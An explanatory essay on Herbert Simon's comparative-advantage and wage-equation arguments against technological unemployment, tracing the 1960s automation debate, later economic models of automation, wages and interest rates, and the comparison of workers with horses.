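# Herbert Simon's comparative advantage argument against technological unemployment

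## Simon's argument in the automation debate of the 1960s

Technological unemployment is a lasting loss of work caused by machines. It differs from unemployment that occurs because people and firms spend too little, and from the time people spend between jobs. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who helped found artificial intelligence and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, argued in the 1960s that machines would not cause it. His argument is unusual because he also expected machines to be able to do any human job within a generation.

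Simon based part of his case on comparative advantage, a principle from trade theory about who should do which task when one producer is better at all of them. The principle explains which work people will do, but not whether they will have work or what wage it will pay. For those questions Simon needed two further arguments, one about demand and another, which he put into equations, about wages and interest rates.

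### The fear of cybernation

The best-known statement of the fear Simon was answering was a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Lyndon Johnson in March of that year. According to a later history of the debate in The American Interest, the committee had 35 members, mostly left-wing intellectuals, activists and technologists. They included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automated, self-regulating machines. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

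The committee argued that people had until then earned the right to consume by contributing to production, mainly through jobs. Cybernated machines, it said, could turn out almost unlimited goods with little human help. The people they displaced would fall back on unemployment insurance and welfare and would buy very little. Firms would then produce less, and more workers would lose their jobs. The country would have both poverty and idle capacity, and economic expansion of the old kind would not fix this. The committee wanted to cut the link between income and jobs and guarantee everyone an income.

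The committee pointed out that output per man-hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number, because the statistics left out those who had given up looking. It said that a durable machine might already cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced. It also cited Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz's statement that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high school graduate, while the Labor Department expected as many as 30 percent of students to drop out of high school.

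The committee concluded from Wirtz's remark that a person would need at least a high school diploma to compete with such machines. This argument is about whether people or machines are better at the job. Simon replied that this does not determine which of them ends up doing it.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

A producer has an absolute advantage in a task when it produces more per hour than another producer does. The opportunity cost of a task is the value of the best alternative use of the time or machine. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when its opportunity cost is lower than the other producer's, which is possible even if it is worse at every task. With two producers and two tasks, each has the comparative advantage in one task, unless one producer is better by exactly the same ratio in both, in which case it makes no difference who does what. For example, if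 the first gives up less arithmetic for each letter typed, the second gives up less typing for each sum done.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, credits the principle to the economist David Ricardo and illustrates it with two office workers, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work. It may still make economic sense to leave all the secretarial work to the weaker worker if the stronger one's lead is greater in management. The mathematician Charles Babbage, whom Langlois quotes, had already applied the idea to workshops, arguing that a man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend his time turning a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence. With twelve pence to the shilling, a day of his at the wheel would use labor worth sixteen to twenty times what the job normally costs, however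 well he turned it.

Simon counted the machine as one more producer of this sort.

### A technological radical and an economic conservative

In his short book *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. The sociologist Daniel Bell explained the labels in *The New York Review of Books* in November 1965. Simon believed, against the skeptics, that computers would achieve revolutionary things in decision-making and problem-solving and might become "thinking machines", but he expected no great economic disruption.

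A hostile review best shows how radical the first half was. Gray (1970), a graduate student who reviewed the book for *The Michigan Daily*, reported Simon's claim that in less than twenty-five years technology would be able to replace humans with machines in all organizational functions. Nearly automatic factories that could maintain and repair themselves would come much sooner, and clerical work would be even easier to automate. Simon also included decisions that follow no fixed program, which managers like to think of as their own. By Gray's account, he included the work of teachers, psychiatrists, physicians and corporate vice-presidents. In another much-quoted sentence, Simon predicted that machines would within 20 years be capable "of doing any work a man can do". The American Interest dates that sentence to 1956, though others date it to 1965.

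The forecasts were wrong about the dates, but having made them, Simon could not consistently argue that people would keep their jobs because computers could never exercise judgment. That argument would hold only as long as computers lacked that ability. His claims, as Gray reports them, were about what technology would be *able* to do. He treated whether it would be worthwhile to use a machine for a given task as a separate, economic question.

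Simon had already drawn the distinction in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", in which he tried to describe the economy of 1985. He wrote it for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school. In the passage that Langlois quotes, Simon noted that people had almost ceased to matter as a source of power, and that machines had taken over many simple, repetitive sequences of eye, brain and hand. He wrote that people kept their greatest comparative advantage in using the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", in using the senses and hands flexibly, and in using the legs, "on rough terrain as well as smooth", to carry all this equipment wherever someone needed it.

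The passage is about comparative advantage, though it is also partly a list of things that machines of 1960 did badly. People could keep their comparative advantage on rough ground even if a machine outdid them there, provided the machine outdid them by more in the office. Read only as a list of weaknesses, the passage fits poorly with the forecast that machines would soon do everything, and Langlois finds it surprising given Simon's bold predictions about artificial intelligence. Langlois makes a related argument. He expects people to crowd into the kinds of thinking and moving for which evolution equipped them, and machines into work with a well-defined structure. He does not base this only on the limits of artificial intelligence, since he thinks it will still make economic sense to build machines that are very good at a few things.

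Langlois also judged in 2002 that the predictions in the 1960 essay had held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about artificial intelligence. The praise is deserved, but the essay was tested only while people still had large absolute advantages, because machines in 1985 and 2002 could not do every kind of work that people can. Simon's harder claim, that people would be employed even alongside machines that could, remained untested.

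Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, a dictionary entry that cites page 6 of Simon's 1965 book, correctly says that people and machines both go to the processes in which they are relatively more productive. But it ends with a common misreading of the principle, giving people the tasks that *only* people can do. If Simon's argument depended on such tasks, a machine able to do everything would refute it.

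### Bookkeepers and stenographers

Simon illustrates the argument in the 1965 book with two office jobs, in a passage that Bell's reply quotes. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon said, we should expect the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees to fall and the number of stenographers to rise.

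To see why, call what a person does in an hour one unit, in either job.

| | Arithmetic in an hour | Dictation in an hour | What one unit of dictation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 units of arithmetic |
| Person | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 unit of arithmetic |

The computer has an enormous absolute advantage in both jobs. But for each unit of dictation it takes, the computer gives up ten units of arithmetic, while a person gives up only one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in dictation, and the computer has it in arithmetic.

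Suppose an office has one hour of computer time and a hundred hours of human time. The computer is 100 times as fast as a person at dictation and 1,000 times as fast at arithmetic. If the computer takes dictation and the people do arithmetic, the office gets 100 units of each. If they swap, it still gets 100 units of dictation but gets 1,000 of arithmetic. The extra 900 units come from reassigning the work, since neither the people nor the computer has become faster.

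Simon's ratios compare the computer with trained bookkeepers in one job and trained stenographers in the other, and the table simplifies by assuming that a bookkeeper who changes jobs is immediately as good as a stenographer. The result holds even if the bookkeeper is much slower. A bookkeeper who took dictation at a fifth of a stenographer's speed would give up five units of arithmetic for each unit of dictation, half of what the computer gives up. The advantage disappears at a tenth of a stenographer's speed. Below that, the bookkeeper would do better to stay with arithmetic, and the example gives no reason to expect a move. The argument therefore depends in part on how far and how fast people can retrain, which the two speed ratios do not measure.

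On Simon's account, markets reach this arrangement without anyone calculating it. Bell explained that a firm decides whether to use a new technology by comparing the costs of labor and capital, and that the mix of jobs shifts with the ratios between human and machine productivity. Simon's example concerns this mix, since he predicted the number of stenographers *per thousand employees*, and a share can rise while the total falls. A firm that went from a thousand employees to four hundred might well have a larger proportion of stenographers.

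Bell wrote that automation leaves fewer people in a factory or office per unit of output and per unit of equipment, but not necessarily fewer in total, because the total depends on the level of demand. He traced Simon's point about comparative advantage to Adam Smith, though Ricardo would have been the better attribution, and his point about demand to John Maynard Keynes. The speed ratios do not determine the stenographers' wage, which Simon addressed in a separate argument.

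### Would there be enough demand?

Bell had already argued against the committee before Simon's book reached him. His essay in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 relied mostly on evidence of how little automation had happened. Output per man-hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3 percent since the war. The largest gains were in agriculture, at 5.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1959, which Bell attributed to surplus workers leaving the farms for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing the postwar figure was 2.5 percent. A Labor Department study of 36 large industries found no likelihood that 16 of them would use computers in the coming decade. In ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years, and no more than 2 percent of those had lost their jobs.

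Donald Michael, the writer from whom Bell took the word "cybernation", objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that productivity figures did not deserve the authority Bell gave them. He quoted the statistician Solomon Fabricant to show that the measurement of technological change was still unsettled. Bell answered that Fabricant had gone on to call productivity probably the best measure available and had found no acceleration in it. Bell seems to have been right about the facts of the early 1960s. But the federal survey is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the government was a growing employer, and he conceded that growing industries would add fewer jobs with automation than without it.

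Bell and Simon are usually counted as allies in this debate, but they reached the same conclusion from different premises. Bell thought that a manufacturing economy run by computers with a handful of workers was science fiction, while Simon thought it was coming. If automation is slow, ordinary growth can absorb the people it displaces, but Simon needed a theory of what happens when machines can do everything, and most of Bell's figures did not help him with that.

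The two camps were closer on demand than their tone suggests. In his essay, Bell calculated that with a labor force of 70 million and productivity growing at 3 percent, the economy had to add about two million jobs a year to offset productivity growth, and another million and a half for young people entering the labor force. The economist Ben Seligman, who had signed the memorandum, did nearly the same calculation in Commentary's *Automation and the State* and arrived at 2.1 million and 1.5 million. Both concluded that output had grown too slowly, but they disagreed about the remedy. Bell thought that government spending could close the gap whenever the government chose to, and pointed to a decade of full employment in western Europe and Japan. Seligman and his allies, as Bell described them, did not believe that such methods could solve the problem in the American economy.

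The deeper doubt about demand came from another economist, Robert Heilbroner, whom Modern Age lists among the signers of the memorandum. Heilbroner reviewed Simon's book in March 1966, and *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013), a history of the episode, quotes the central passages. Heilbroner argued that even if society employed most people as "psychiatrists, artists, or whatever", employment would have an upper limit because people would want to buy only so much. Simon expected the average family to have $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. Heilbroner continued the series to $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 a century on. He said that unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium", demand must hit a ceiling somewhere along the way.

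The joke contains a serious objection to the premise of the stenographer example. Comparative advantage works because the computer has more valuable work to do than take dictation. Suppose the office needs only 100 units of dictation and 100 of arithmetic. The computer can do all of it in an hour and six minutes. If it then has nothing else to do, its opportunity cost is zero, and no one gains from giving the dictation to a person. Simon's argument about who does what therefore depends on people continuing to want more than the machines already produce.

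Simon answered in The New York Review of Books in May 1966. He agreed that workers had lost their places in agriculture and manufacturing, since the point of technical progress is to let fewer people produce more, but he said they had not lost their place in the labor market as a whole. After half a century of rapid technological advance, at nearly the same pace as in 1966, unemployment was below 4 percent and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He replied to the argument about a ceiling on demand that Heilbroner was worrying about the year 2046, while he was worrying about his own generation and his children's. He asked whether Heilbroner believed that either of them would have trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average Simon expected for 1986, or even $28,000, the average he expected for 2006. He said the world's economic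 problems for the next two generations would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance".

The fall in unemployment was strong evidence for Simon's side. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had described a rate stuck around 5.5 percent and had called the promise of jobs a hoax. Two years later the rate was below 4 percent, and it later fell to 3.4. Computers had not become less capable, so they can hardly have been what was keeping unemployment high. In 1966 the national commission that Johnson had set up on the question, with Bell as a member, also rejected the idea that technology was to blame for much of the unemployment. However, the history in The American Interest attributes the fall to 3.4 percent to the Vietnam War, and the committee had explicitly said that military and space spending was propping up employment. A wartime boom shows that enough spending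 will create jobs. It is weaker evidence that peacetime demand would have done so unaided, which is closer to what Simon needed to support his claim that market mechanisms could carry the main burden of adjustment.

Simon's income forecast did badly. He predicted that average income would double from $14,000 in 1986 to $28,000 in 2006, which requires growth of about 3.5 percent a year. At the 3 percent that Heilbroner ascribed to him, it would have reached only about $25,000. Akst calculates that $28,000 in 1966 dollars is worth more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars. He considers the forecast wrong and explains that nobody at the time foresaw the stagnation of middle-class incomes. That explanation fits only loosely, because Simon forecast an average, which can grow while middle-class incomes stagnate. The error does not weaken the comparative advantage argument, which implies no particular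 rate of growth, but it does mean that Simon's dispute with Heilbroner was never tested. Akst thinks Simon was plainly right that people would find things to spend such incomes on, and he probably was, but the typical family has not had that much to spend.

Simon returned to the subject in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, a reply to Seligman. He complained that Michael, Heilbroner, Seligman and others were pushing automation toward the top of the liberal agenda, ahead of more important issues. He also said their picture of the future was inconsistent, since jobless people would eat until they vomited yet have no money for food. This is a fair answer to Heilbroner, because a society whose members cannot afford food still has unmet wants. It is a weaker answer to the memorandum, whose whole complaint was that machines could produce the food but the jobless could not pay for it. That problem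 comes from how people get their income, and more wants would not solve it.

Simon accepted that automation could hurt some people. Even Gray, who accused him of playing games with the reader, quotes his rule that a society which gains from a change should "compensate generously" those it would otherwise harm. But by Gray's account, Simon also held that automation displaces people only temporarily because it creates new jobs. Gray objected that Simon had obviously not talked with the former coal miners of Appalachia. Later evidence gives that objection some support. According to Akst, the share of American men outside the formal labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent, and men who lost factory jobs often never went back to work. Akst blames some combination of trade and technology, but acknowledges that early retirement accounts for part of the rise. The unemployment rate,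 on which Simon had relied, leaves out men who have stopped looking for work, a gap the committee had complained about in 1964.

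## Simon's argument that wages would rise, and later tests of it

Comparative advantage does not determine how much the stenographer earns. If a computer takes dictation a hundred times as fast, no office will pay more for an hour of the stenographer's time than for thirty-six seconds of the computer's, and whether that is a good wage depends on the price of computer time. Simon also argues in *The Shape of Automation* that wages would rise, but in that argument the outcome depends on the interest rate.

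Few economists seem to have remembered Simon's argument. The economist Joshua Gans came across it by luck and explained it on the blog Digitopoly.

### The wage equation

Simon imagined an economy that makes a single good. People can consume the good or save it, and what they save becomes capital, which firms combine with labor to make more of the good. A firm that uses one unit as capital must repay the unit plus interest, so each unit costs it 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. People save more when capital earns more than this and less when it earns less. Labor is the only input whose quantity is fixed.

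Firms can choose among techniques. Each technique has a labor coefficient, *a*, the labor needed to make one unit of output, and a capital coefficient, *b*, the capital needed. Set the price of the good at 1 and call the wage *w*. Competition makes the cost of a unit equal to its price:

wa + (1 + r)b = 1

The wage is therefore what remains of a unit of output after the firm pays for the capital used to produce it, divided by the amount of labor used.

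As an illustration (the numbers are not Simon's), suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10 percent. Payments to capital take 0.55 of each unit of output, which leaves 0.45 for half a unit of labor, so the wage is 0.90. If labor becomes 10 percent more productive, *a* falls to about 0.455 and the wage rises to 0.99. If capital becomes 10 percent more productive instead, *b* falls to about 0.455, payments to capital fall to 0.50 of each unit, and the wage rises to 1.00.

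Workers gain from better machines they do not own because the machines lead firms to compete for labor. At the old wage, a firm with the better technique makes a profit, so it and its rivals expand, which requires both capital and workers. Savers will provide more capital at 10 percent interest, but the supply of workers is fixed, so firms bid up the wage until the profit is gone. Simon concluded that while the interest rate stays constant, "an advance in technology can only produce a rising level of real wages."

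In a comment on Gans's post, a reader used the same starting figures and got a wage of 0.8 when capital became more productive, which would have refuted Simon. However, the reader had lowered the price of output to 0.9 while leaving the price of capital at 1. In Simon's economy, output and capital are the same good, so they must have the same price. The prices of real machines and groceries can differ, which matters to whether his argument applies outside the model.

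### Simon's exception

Simon saw one way for technology to lower wages. A new technique might save a lot of labor but need more capital. If many firms adopted it, capital would become scarce and interest rates would rise sharply.

Suppose the new technique has a labor coefficient of 0.2 and a capital coefficient of 0.7. The table gives the highest wage a firm using each technique could pay without making a loss.

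| Interest rate | Old technique (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | Labor-saving technique (a = 0.2, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 15 percent | 0.85 | 0.975 |
| 20 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25 percent | 0.75 | 0.625 |

At an interest rate of 10 percent, workers gain a lot from the new technique. But it uses so much capital that its advantage shrinks quickly as the rate rises. Above about 17 percent, workers earn less than the 0.90 they started with. At 20 percent the two techniques cost the same, and above that firms would go back to the old one.

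Interest could get that high if savers were slow to add capital. The old technique uses one unit of capital per worker and the labor-saving one uses 3.5. If the country has only two units per worker, some firms have to keep the old technique, and competition for capital raises the interest rate to 20 percent, where both techniques cost the same. Income per worker, after replacing the capital used up, is then 1.20, compared with 1.00 when everyone used the old technique with one unit each. But the wage has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, so the owners of capital receive more than the whole gain.

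This lasts only until the shortage ends. Once savers have built up 3.5 units of capital per worker, interest can return to 10 percent and the wage rises to 1.15. Simon's optimism depends on an elastic supply of capital, meaning that savers provide as much capital as firms want without the interest rate rising.

### Caselli and Manning's more general result

Gans wrote his post because two economists at the London School of Economics had just reached the same result as Simon without knowing of his work. In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) asked whether new technology could harm the average worker, or even all workers. They learned of Simon's 1965 book when their paper was too close to publication to add an acknowledgment.

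Caselli and Manning's model is much less simplified than Simon's. An earlier version (Caselli and Manning 2017) allows any number of goods and types of worker. New technology can take any form, as long as it does not raise the cost of making anything at given wages and prices. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are perfectly competitive, and that the interest rate is constant. They also assume that the number of workers of each type is fixed and that everyone will work for any wage above zero. This last assumption nearly rules out unemployment from the start, because people who will accept any wage can find work unless their labor is worth nothing.

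On these assumptions, an improvement in technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker. It also raises the average wage, as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumption goods. When investment goods get cheaper, the owners of existing capital earn less from it, and more of the extra output goes to labor. Most data show that investment goods have become relatively cheaper.

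Caselli and Manning accept that even if the average wage rises, some types of worker may see their wages fall to zero, and a majority could lose. But they argue that people can choose an occupation at the start of their careers, and that if enough of them move toward better-paid work to keep the wage gaps between occupations constant, all wages rise together. They consider this a fair approximation because employment in different occupations has changed enormously over time, while relative wages have changed only modestly. The argument is less comforting for a fifty-year-old whose occupation disappears. They also compare only the long-run positions before and after a change, leaving out the years in between.

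The condition on investment goods replaces Simon's assumption that there is only one good. In the online appendix, Caselli and Manning construct a case where average wages can fall. A new technology makes capital far more productive in consumer industries but does not make capital easier to produce. Firms want more machines, so machines become expensive, and their owners can end up with more than the entire gain. Caselli and Manning do not present the case as plausible. They also mention that robots might depend on some rare earth, whose owners could then benefit instead of workers.

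Caselli and Manning also treated a rising interest rate as a hypothetical. In a version of their model with one good, the change in the wage equals the extra output per worker minus the product of capital per worker and the rise in the interest rate, so workers lose if that product is larger than the extra output. But Caselli and Manning could not see why new technology would raise the interest rate in the long run, because in standard models the rate depends on economic growth and on how patient people are.

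### Moll, Rachel and Restrepo on the supply of capital

Ben Moll, another economist, replied under Gans's post that he and two colleagues had a project in which "we break this result". In *Uneven Growth* (2022), Moll, Rachel and Restrepo supplied the missing reason for interest rates to rise. They cite Simon's book among works that assume a perfectly elastic supply of capital, an assumption they consider extreme.

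The assumption usually enters through a convenient fiction: that the whole population saves like one household that lives forever. If capital earns more than this household needs to make waiting worthwhile, it keeps saving until the return falls back. Moll and colleagues use households that sometimes lose their entire wealth. The owner may die without leaving it to anyone, a business may fail, or an heir may spend everything. Each household then starts again with nothing but its wages, and capital has to pay a premium to induce households to accumulate enough of it. In the simplest version of their model, the long-run return is

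r = ρ + pσα

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, *p* is the rate at which households lose their fortunes, σ measures how strongly people resist shifting consumption from one time to another, and α is capital's share of net income. Automation raises α, and so it raises the return permanently. If households never lose their fortunes, *p* is zero and the return stays at ρ, as in Simon's case.

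The percentage gain in productivity equals labor's share of income times the percentage rise in wages, plus capital's share times the percentage rise in the rental price of capital. Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5 percent, capital's share is 34.5 percent, and the rental price of capital rises by 10 percent, or about one percentage point. Capital's term is then about 3.5 percent, which is more than the whole productivity gain, so average wages have to fall by between 1 and 2 percent.

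Moll and colleagues also simulated automation that raises capital's share from 34.5 to 43 percent between 1980 and 2014, as happened in the United States. The return to wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent, and output rises by 11 percent. Average wages are 3 percent lower in 2020 and 1 percent lower in the long run. With a perfectly elastic supply of capital, the same automation would have raised average wages in the long run. The supply of capital in the simulation still responds strongly to the return, increasing by roughly half when the return rises by one percentage point.

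The size of the fall depends on how little this automation adds to productivity. They assume that it cuts the cost of the automated tasks by 30 percent, which raises productivity in the whole economy by only 2.5 percent. With a gain of 5 percent and the same rise in the price of capital, average wages would rise by more than 2 percent under the accounting above. So they refuted the claim Simon derived from his model, that technology *must* raise average wages, but did not show that technology usually lowers them.

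Slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* point out that if wages fall for this reason, the cause is too little investment rather than too much. More saving would then be the natural remedy, but Acemoglu (2024), in *Capital and Wages*, gives a reason to doubt that it would always work. More capital raises wages if technology stays the same, but abundant capital also encourages firms to develop and adopt more automation. Acemoglu shows that, because of this response, a higher saving rate can reduce wages at first and then slow their growth, even in an economy where wages rise over the long run.

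### Evidence on wages and interest rates

Government bond yields fell for much of the period after 1980 while automation continued, which seems to support Simon's argument. Moll and colleagues reply that bond yields are the wrong measure, because the owners of capital hold riskier assets too. They estimate that the overall return to investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980. This rise fits their account, but other things, including firms' growing market power, could also have caused it.

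The average wage can rise even as labor's share of income falls, because it equals that share multiplied by output per worker, and output per worker may grow by more than the share shrinks. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in the US labor share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further decline would raise average wages in all twelve industrialized countries they examined. These estimates call for caution because the formula behind them uses the logarithm of capital per hour of labor, which depends on the units of measurement. If capital per hour is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, it is less than one, so its logarithm is negative and the formula can give the opposite answer.

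The boom in AI investment tests more directly whether the supply of capital is elastic. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), the five largest investors in AI data centers spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion by 2027, about a fifth of all private investment in the United States. Yet private investment as a share of the economy has stayed roughly flat since 2018, because housing investment has weakened. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) reports that investment in information equipment and software kept growing through the third quarter of 2026 despite high interest rates, while business investment outside the AI-related categories was below its recent peak.

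In September 2026 the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*, reports that Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh partly blamed borrowing by the companies that build data centers. The investment firm PIMCO attributes most of the rise to the conflict in Iran and expectations about the Fed, and most bond investors point to the federal deficit. Even so, AI investment seems to have displaced some other investment, which is what should happen if savers do not supply unlimited capital at a constant rate. But Simon's argument and the replies to it are about interest rates after savers have had time to respond, and a boom of a few years is too short to show where those rates will settle.

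### A technique that needs no labor

In all of these models, production still needs people, so labor can remain the scarce factor. Caselli and Manning briefly consider robots that are identical to people or better. Labor is then no longer a fixed factor, and in their model wages and the prices of all goods fall to zero, a state they call total abundance. They add that comparing long-run positions suits this case poorly, since no economy could reach that state at once.

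Simon's equation gives a less extreme answer, though the following calculation is not his. Suppose a technique has a labor coefficient of zero and a capital coefficient of 0.8. At 10 percent interest, a unit of output costs 0.88 to make and sells for 1, so firms invest in the technique. Because it uses no labor, they don't compete for workers, and their profits cannot end up in wages. They compete for capital instead, which raises its return until the cost of a unit equals its price. This happens at 25 percent, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

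Firms that employ people have to pay 25 percent for their capital as well. With the old technique, capital now costs 0.625 of each unit of output, which leaves 0.375 for half a unit of labor, so the wage is 0.75. Firms using the labor-saving technique from the earlier example could pay a wage of only 0.625, so they would abandon it.

More saving does not help in this case, because every unit of capital turns into 1.25 units without any labor, however much capital there already is. In the earlier example, saving ended the shortage because each additional machine needed workers and the number of workers was limited. Here it makes the economy grow faster but leaves the return at 25 percent. People still have work, at a wage one-sixth lower than before, while total income grows.

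Further improvements in the labor-free technique lower wages more. If its capital coefficient falls to 0.6, the return on capital rises to about 67 percent and the highest wage possible with the old technique falls to 0.33. At a coefficient of 0.5, that wage is zero. This reverses Simon's rule that more productive capital raises wages. Improvements in techniques that use labor still raise wages. If the old technique needed half as much labor, the wage could be 1.50 even with a 25 percent return on capital.

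## The comparison of workers with horses, from 1965 to 2026

Horses are the usual counterexample to Simon's argument. When tractors and trucks arrived, horses must still have had a comparative advantage in the job where they were least far behind, yet most working horses disappeared. Cowen (2012), in *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?*, asked where the theory fails for them. In 2015, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued that most workers would still have useful tasks alongside far more capable robots. The economist Brad DeLong replied in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* that one could have said the same of horses a century earlier. He added that if automation makes goods cheap enough for people to live on lower pay, it should also have made oats cheap enough to keep horses in work.

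### Simon's answer

Simon himself discussed the comparison with horses in the first chapter of *The Shape of Automation*. According to Gray, he was reporting a parallel that someone else had drawn. The number of horses had fallen from 21 million in 1915 to 2 million by 1960, because a horse no longer produced enough "to pay its keep". Gray leaves out Simon's reply, which Gans gives on Digitopoly. Simon replied that the existence of horses depended on the market, so when demand for them fell, the supply soon fell too, and that this need not happen with people.

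Simon's reply addresses the size of the population and is convincing on that point. Farmers bred horses for work and stopped when the work no longer paid, but parents do not have children to meet the demand for labor, so the population stays about the same size if that demand falls.

The reply does not solve the problem of wages and makes it harder. The fall in the number of horses supported the value of the remaining horses' work. If the number of workers stays the same, a fall in the demand for labor reduces their wages by more than it would if their number also fell. Simon relied on his equation to address wages, but its reassuring result fails once a technique needs no labor.

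### Leontief's version

The economist Wassily Leontief, who later won a Nobel Prize, made the comparison famous. Some writers date it to 1966 and others to 1983. He used it in both years, each time after Simon's book had appeared. The 1966 version is in his review, in The New York Review of Books of December 15, of the report by the automation commission on which Bell had served. The 1983 version is in a chapter he wrote for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*. The blog Fabius Maximus reprinted the chapter in 2015.

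In 1966 Leontief attacked the view, which Simon shared, that enough spending would keep everyone employed. He imagined a national horse commission that met in 1907, found that horses had more work and more oats than ever, and projected the trend forward. Ten years later it would have recommended tax cuts and public spending, which could not have saved the horses' jobs. Its statistics would even have looked encouraging, because farm output per horse rises when farms produce more with fewer horses. Leontief returned to this misleading statistic in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), where he noted that output per horse kept rising while horses were becoming less worth using.

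In his 1983 chapter, Leontief accepted that lower wages can delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. But he expected machines to keep improving without limit, while wages can fall only so far. He thought the market would deal with surplus workers as it had dealt with surplus horses unless people voted to prevent it, and he recommended shorter working hours and payments to supplement wages.

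### How many horses there were

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), count more than 21 million horses and mules in the United States in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960. Other writers give different totals, mostly because they count different animals. Leontief's figure of 20 million for 1910 includes only horses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the American tractor, count horses and mules of all ages, but only those on farms, and put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918. Without animals under three years old, which were too young to count as working stock, the peak is 20.7 million in 1923. Another 3.45 million horses lived off farms in 1910, but only 380,000 did by 1925. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, gives 27.3 million for 1920.

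On any of these counts, the number had fallen by roughly 85 to 90 percent by 1960, but a government survey in 1999 found 5.3 million.

### Earnings, upkeep and breeding

England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark points out that all the horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would have been too low to pay for their feed.

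*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by the economist Tim H, uses an example to show how this fits with comparative advantage. In a day, a horse can plow one acre or do five ton-miles of haulage (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). A tractor can plow five acres or do fifty ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. If a farmer with one of each has the horse plow one acre, the tractor can do ten more ton-miles. The horse's day is worth what the farmer earns from those ten ton-miles. If the horse costs more than that to keep for a day, the farmer is better off without it.

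The price of tractors limits what a farmer will pay for a horse's work. A tractor plows as much in a fifth of a day as a horse does in a full day, so a farmer who can hire tractors freely will pay at most a fifth of a tractor's daily price for a day of the horse's work. Suppose, with invented prices and ignoring the driver's wages, that a tractor costs $10 a day and a horse costs $1 a day to keep. The horse's work is worth up to $2 a day, so the farmer keeps it. If the price of a tractor falls to $4 a day, the horse's comparative advantage in plowing stays the same, but its work is worth at most 80 cents a day, less than its keep, so the farmer gets rid of it.

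Feeding horses took a lot of land. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a mature farm horse ate the yield of about three acres of cropland a year, and between 1880 and 1920 draft animals on and off farms consumed the output of about 27 percent of harvested cropland. That land could feed people instead, and the economics writer Noah Smith attributes the horses' decline to this competition for shared resources. Feed became cheaper, as DeLong's argument implies. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but the number of horses kept falling.

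When a reader asked why the value of a horse's work should have fallen faster than the price of its feed, Tim H guessed that the other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, had not come down. Olmstead and Rhode's figures suggest that the farmer's time mattered a good deal. In 1944 tractors saved American farmers about 940 million hours of field work compared with the years around 1920, and another 760 million hours of looking after animals.

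Owners decided how many horses there would be. A foal paid off only if several years of work would cover the cost of raising and keeping it. The total number of farm horses and mules peaked in 1918, five years before the number of working-age animals did, which suggests that farmers cut back on breeding well before they cut back on using horses. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, though the share rose later in the decade. The number of horses fell largely because farmers did not replace the old ones, as Simon's reply implies.

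### Why earlier machines had not replaced horses

For a long time new technology had increased the demand for horses. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road, and cheaper transport led people to ship more goods. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. Of the 29 that ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one was left by 1833. But railways also created work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

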